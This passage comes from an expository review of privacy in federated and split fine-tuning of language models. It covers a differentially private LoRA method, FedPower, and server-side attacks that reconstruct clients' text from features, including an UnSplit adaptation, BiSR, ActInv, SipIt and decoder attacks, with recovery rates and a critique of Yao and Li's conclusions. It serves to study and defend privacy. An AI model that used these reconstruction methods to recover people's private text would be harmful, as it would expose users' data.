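Differential privacy relies less on testing against adaptive attacks, because its guarantee holds whatever shadow models the attacker trains. But it is hard to add enough noise without ruining the model's accuracy.

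*Improving Parameter-Efficient Federated Learning with Differentially Private Refactorization* (Tran, Milanova and Patterson, 2026) addresses this problem for language models. Clients often fine-tune these models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A, whose product BA is the change to the model. The server usually averages the Bs and the As separately, which gives the wrong product. For example, if B and A are single numbers, both equal to 1 for one client and 3 for another, the average product is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, but the product of the averages is 2 × 2 = 4. Adding noise for differential privacy makes this error worse.

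Tran and colleagues' method, FedPower, first multiplies each client's two small matrices together, limits the size of the product and averages the results. It then splits the average back into two small matrices, adding noise during that calculation. They proved that the method satisfies differential privacy, and report better accuracy than earlier private LoRA methods on four language tasks. Three membership attacks on the finished model did no better than guessing at any noise level tested. The attacks failed even at the lowest noise level, so they may have been weak, and the proof is the better reason to trust the method.

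In FedPower, the server adds the noise after receiving the clients' updates, so Tran and colleagues assume that the server is honest. FedPower protects clients from people who use the finished model, but not from a server like the one that inferred speakers' gender. Clients had to add the noise themselves to defend against that server.

Participants could also encrypt some layers and add noise to the rest. Mazzone and colleagues, who outline this scheme, estimate that it would save privacy budget in proportion to the share of parameters encrypted. If the digit network takes standard 28 × 28 pixel images, its last layer contains less than 1% of the parameters, so encrypting that layer alone would save almost none of the budget.

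### Can a server read the text in a split language model?

Split learning also lets a client fine-tune a language model too large for its own computer. In 2024, Yao and Li concluded in *Is Split Learning Privacy-Preserving for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models?* that an honest-but-curious server usually can't reconstruct the client's text. Their client held the first transformer layer and the layers before it, which turn each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. It also kept the last layers, because the labels are the text shifted by one token. The server knew the parameters of the public model the client started from, but not how training had changed them.

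Yao and Li adapted UnSplit to this setting. The shadow client starts from the public parameters instead of random ones. The server searches for embeddings instead of pixels, then looks up the token with the nearest embedding. The table gives the share of tokens the server recovered from Wikipedia text in the first two training steps.

| Model | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82.6% | 0.4% |
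| OPT | 43.6% | 3.0% |
| Llama 2 | 36.1% | 0.9% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 29.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 | 19.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen 1.5 | 11.7% | 1.2% |

Yao and Li found text hard to understand when the server recovered less than half of the tokens. They therefore considered only GPT-2 exposed, and only in the first step. Even in that step, the attack on GPT-2 failed when the client held four transformer layers. Yao and Li recommend that clients run the first step on public text and then switch to their private data.

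The sudden drop after one step is strange because, with the optimiser and learning rate used, the first update changes each parameter by only about 0.000005. The server's public copy was still almost exactly right, so the search probably failed for some other reason, which a better attack might avoid.

One likely cause of this resistance is that the client uses dropout during training. When Yao and Li switched it off, the attack recovered over 80% of GPT-2's tokens and over 50% of OPT's in the second step. But dropout is normally off once training ends, so it wouldn't protect someone using the finished model. Yao and Li also think layer normalisation contributes by hiding statistics of the private text from the server. This is doubtful, because standard layer normalisation calculates those statistics afresh from each input.

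The length of the text also mattered. Most tests used passages of 1,024 tokens. With passages of up to 128 tokens, the attack on GPT-2 still recovered over 80% of the tokens in the second step, but at 256 tokens it recovered less than 1%. Many emails and chatbot questions are short enough to be at risk.

Yao and Li also left out attacks that train a decoder, reasoning that the server has no text like the client's. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* describes a family of attacks that train a shadow client or a decoder on auxiliary data. *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the BiSR attack on fine-tuning. According to *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning*, BiSR combines features with gradients and recovers the text better than earlier attacks.

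*What Does the Server See?* (2026) also contradicts one of Yao and Li's theoretical arguments, that different texts can produce the same features. It cites a proof that different inputs to a language model almost always produce different features. Its attack, ActInv, is highly effective and refines a dummy prompt until the features match, much like the 2019 image search. The server in this attack knows the client's parameters exactly and targets someone using a finished model.

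*Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an algorithm called SipIt, which also needs those parameters and recovers the exact text in time proportional to the text's length. The paper also reports a much simpler attack that uses a small decoder trained on pairs of features and tokens. With two layers on the client, the decoder recovered about 59% of tokens, even though it decoded each one separately. Anyone with a copy of a public model can generate as many of these training pairs as they like.

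These attacks don't directly refute the result for fine-tuning, where the client's parameters change. But fine-tuning changes them so little that the public model is already a good shadow client. To make the public model less useful for this, the client would have to change its first layers much more than fine-tuning normally does.

The server may also be able to recover the model's answers. *From Prompts to Responses* (2026) studies a server that tries to reconstruct both the prompt and the answer. A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token goes back through the client's first layers before the model produces the next one. For a prompt of 20 tokens and an answer of 100, the server therefore receives features for 119 tokens, all except the last token of the answer.
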